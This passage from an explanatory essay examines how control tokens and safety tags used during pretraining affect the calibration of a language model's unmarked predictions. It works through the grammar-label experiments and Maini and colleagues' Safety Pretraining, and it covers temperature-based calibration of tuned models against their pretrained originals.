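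Even so, if the continuations were sampled randomly from the models' probabilities, a low rate of grammatical ones should have come with a higher loss. If only 7.2% of a model's sampled continuations are grammatical, the model gives at most that much probability, on average, to the continuations that occur. Its extra loss is then at least −log 0.072, or 2.6 nats per string. Over a typical string of about 100 tokens, that is nearly 0.03 nats per token, many times the differences the researchers measured. The ordinary model could have the same loss only if it made errors that raised its loss by as much without breaking the grammar.

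A likelier explanation is that the models always wrote their most probable next token. The depth-1 model's accuracy on one-token prompts also suggests this. It was 0.200 with a standard deviation of 0.400, exactly what five runs would give if one got every string right and four got none. Random sampling would rarely produce such all-or-nothing results. If the models did always choose the most probable token, each prompt leads to a single continuation, which almost no real string follows to the end. A network can be badly wrong along that continuation while barely raising its average loss or ECE.

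On this reading, the unmarked probabilities may have been well calibrated on ordinary text, but the experiment shows that such calibration doesn't guarantee sensible behaviour when the model generates its own text, especially from a short prompt. A calibration test of the unmarked branch should therefore report short prompts separately and include samples at a temperature of 1.

The labels in this experiment are grammar rules, not rewards, and they carry far more information. Five labels, each as unpredictable as a coin flip, carry 3.47 nats and one carries 0.69, while a control token that marks 5% of sentences as good carries at most 0.20. A single reward token may do little harm, since the model with one label did about as well as the ordinary model on five-token prompts, though its results varied more between runs. However, Korbak and colleagues left only 1% of sentences without a token,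 whereas the grammar experiment left half of its strings unlabeled. Their loss also covered the tokens, which directly trains the model to make the inference that Higuchi and colleagues found to be weak. Nobody seems to have tested which of these differences matters most.

### Marking only bad text

Some developers mark only bad text. This leaves plenty of unmarked text, but it isn't a random sample of the corpus. In the capital example, if bad sentences had a token and good ones had none, the ideal unmarked branch would give Canberra a probability of 0.783 instead of 0.60. Leaving out the token would condition the model on good text, even if the user didn't intend it. The weighted sum would still give 0.60, with the unmarked branch in place of the good branch.

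Maini, Goyal and colleagues took this approach with a 1.7-billion-parameter model in *Safety Pretraining* (2025). They scored web text for harmfulness and inserted a warning tag at random positions in unsafe passages only, so that tags made up 5% of the sequence.

When tags are scattered through unsafe passages, each token without a tag is slight evidence that the passage is safe. Suppose 10% of passages are unsafe and each position in them has a 5% chance of a tag. After 50 tokens with no tag, the chance that the passage is unsafe falls to 0.8%, if the words provide no evidence. Suppose instead that the words alone would make a passage 99% likely to be unsafe. After 100 tokens with no tag, an ideal network would lower that to 37%. It would therefore predict a milder continuation than the same words usually have on the web.

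This may be useful for safety, because people who write harmful prompts don't add warning tags. But it makes the unmarked branch a poor forecast of ordinary text, and the error grows with the length of the prompt. Correcting it would require summing over all the places where tags could have appeared, which is impractical for long texts.

The tag's probability is easier to use. If the network fits its data, the probability that a tag comes next is 5% of the probability that the passage is unsafe, so a tag probability of 0.02 implies a 40% chance that the passage is unsafe. Maini and colleagues use the tag probability to steer generation. At each step, their search program discards the half of candidate continuations with the highest tag probability, then keeps the most likely of the rest. It discards half even when all the candidates are safe, so the frequencies in its output don't match the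 probabilities the network predicts.

They also added to the corpus 100 billion tokens of rewritten web text that explains the risks of harmful material, along with refusals and moral lessons, so even a model that predicted this corpus perfectly wouldn't be predicting the web. They tested the model's accuracy and its resistance to harmful requests, but not its calibration.

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) uses the same tag and search, and varies when in training the safety measures begin. If they begin late, the model first sees unsafe text without a tag and learns to predict it as ordinary text. After they begin, the loss shifts the model's predictions without the tag towards safe text only.

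The table summarizes what each training method teaches the model about text without a token.

| Model | Unmarked training text | What the ideal unmarked branch predicts | Weighted sum available? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak and colleagues | Random 1% of sentences | Whole corpus, with little practice on fully unmarked text | Yes |
| PaLM 2 | All but a fraction | Depends on how Google chose the fraction | Unclear |
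| Gao and colleagues | Last 10% of training | Whole corpus | No |
| Higuchi and colleagues | Random half of strings | All 32 grammars together | No |
| Maini and colleagues | All safe text | Mostly safe text | In principle, but impractical |

### Keeping the original model as the predictor

A developer can avoid these problems by keeping an ordinary model for ordinary forecasts. Developers who fine-tune a model already have one, and those who use a KL penalty already run it during training. Its calibration doesn't depend on how much text they left unmarked or change with later training. Developers who use control tokens from the start of pretraining have no such copy, so they would have to train a second model on the same corpus.

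A pretrained model can also help calibrate the model tuned from it. In *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) start from the finding that pretrained models are usually well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, while tuned ones are overconfident. They adjust the tuned model's temperature until its confidence resembles the pretrained model's. This method requires questions but not their correct answers.

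Matching the tuned model's confidence to the original's on every question makes the tuned model underconfident, because when the two disagree, the original's confidence is in a different answer. Suppose they disagree on 20% of questions, and on those the original is right 30% of the time and the tuned model 60%. If the tuned model copied the original's confidence perfectly, its average confidence would be 6 percentage points below its accuracy.

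Disagreements between the two models also distort the temperature. If the tuned model chooses an answer to which the original gave less than an even share of the probability, such as 0.10 among four options, the best temperature for that question is infinite, which gives every option 0.25. The researchers therefore set the temperature using only questions where both models choose the same answer.

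For Gemma-3-12B-Instruct, this lowered the average ECE across the 57 subjects of MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, from 23.68% to 8.60%. Ordinary temperature scaling, which uses correct answers, reached 9.75%. The predictor can also be a different model from the one the tuned model was trained from. With the pretrained Gemma model as the predictor, GPT-4o's ECE on medical questions fell from 21.23% to 6.99%.

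The same method could work inside a reward-conditioned model, with the unmarked branch guiding the good branch. This would remove the need for a second model, but it would work only if the unmarked branch were well calibrated on those questions.

Adjusting the temperature can correct a model's confidence in its top answer, but it generally can't recover the original forecast. In the model whose fine-tuning at β = 0.5 raised the probability of Canberra from 0.60 to 0.893, restoring the original ratio of Canberra to Sydney would take a temperature of 4.0, while restoring the ratio of Sydney to Melbourne would take 1.7. No single temperature restores both ratios, so a developer who wants the original frequencies still needs the original model.
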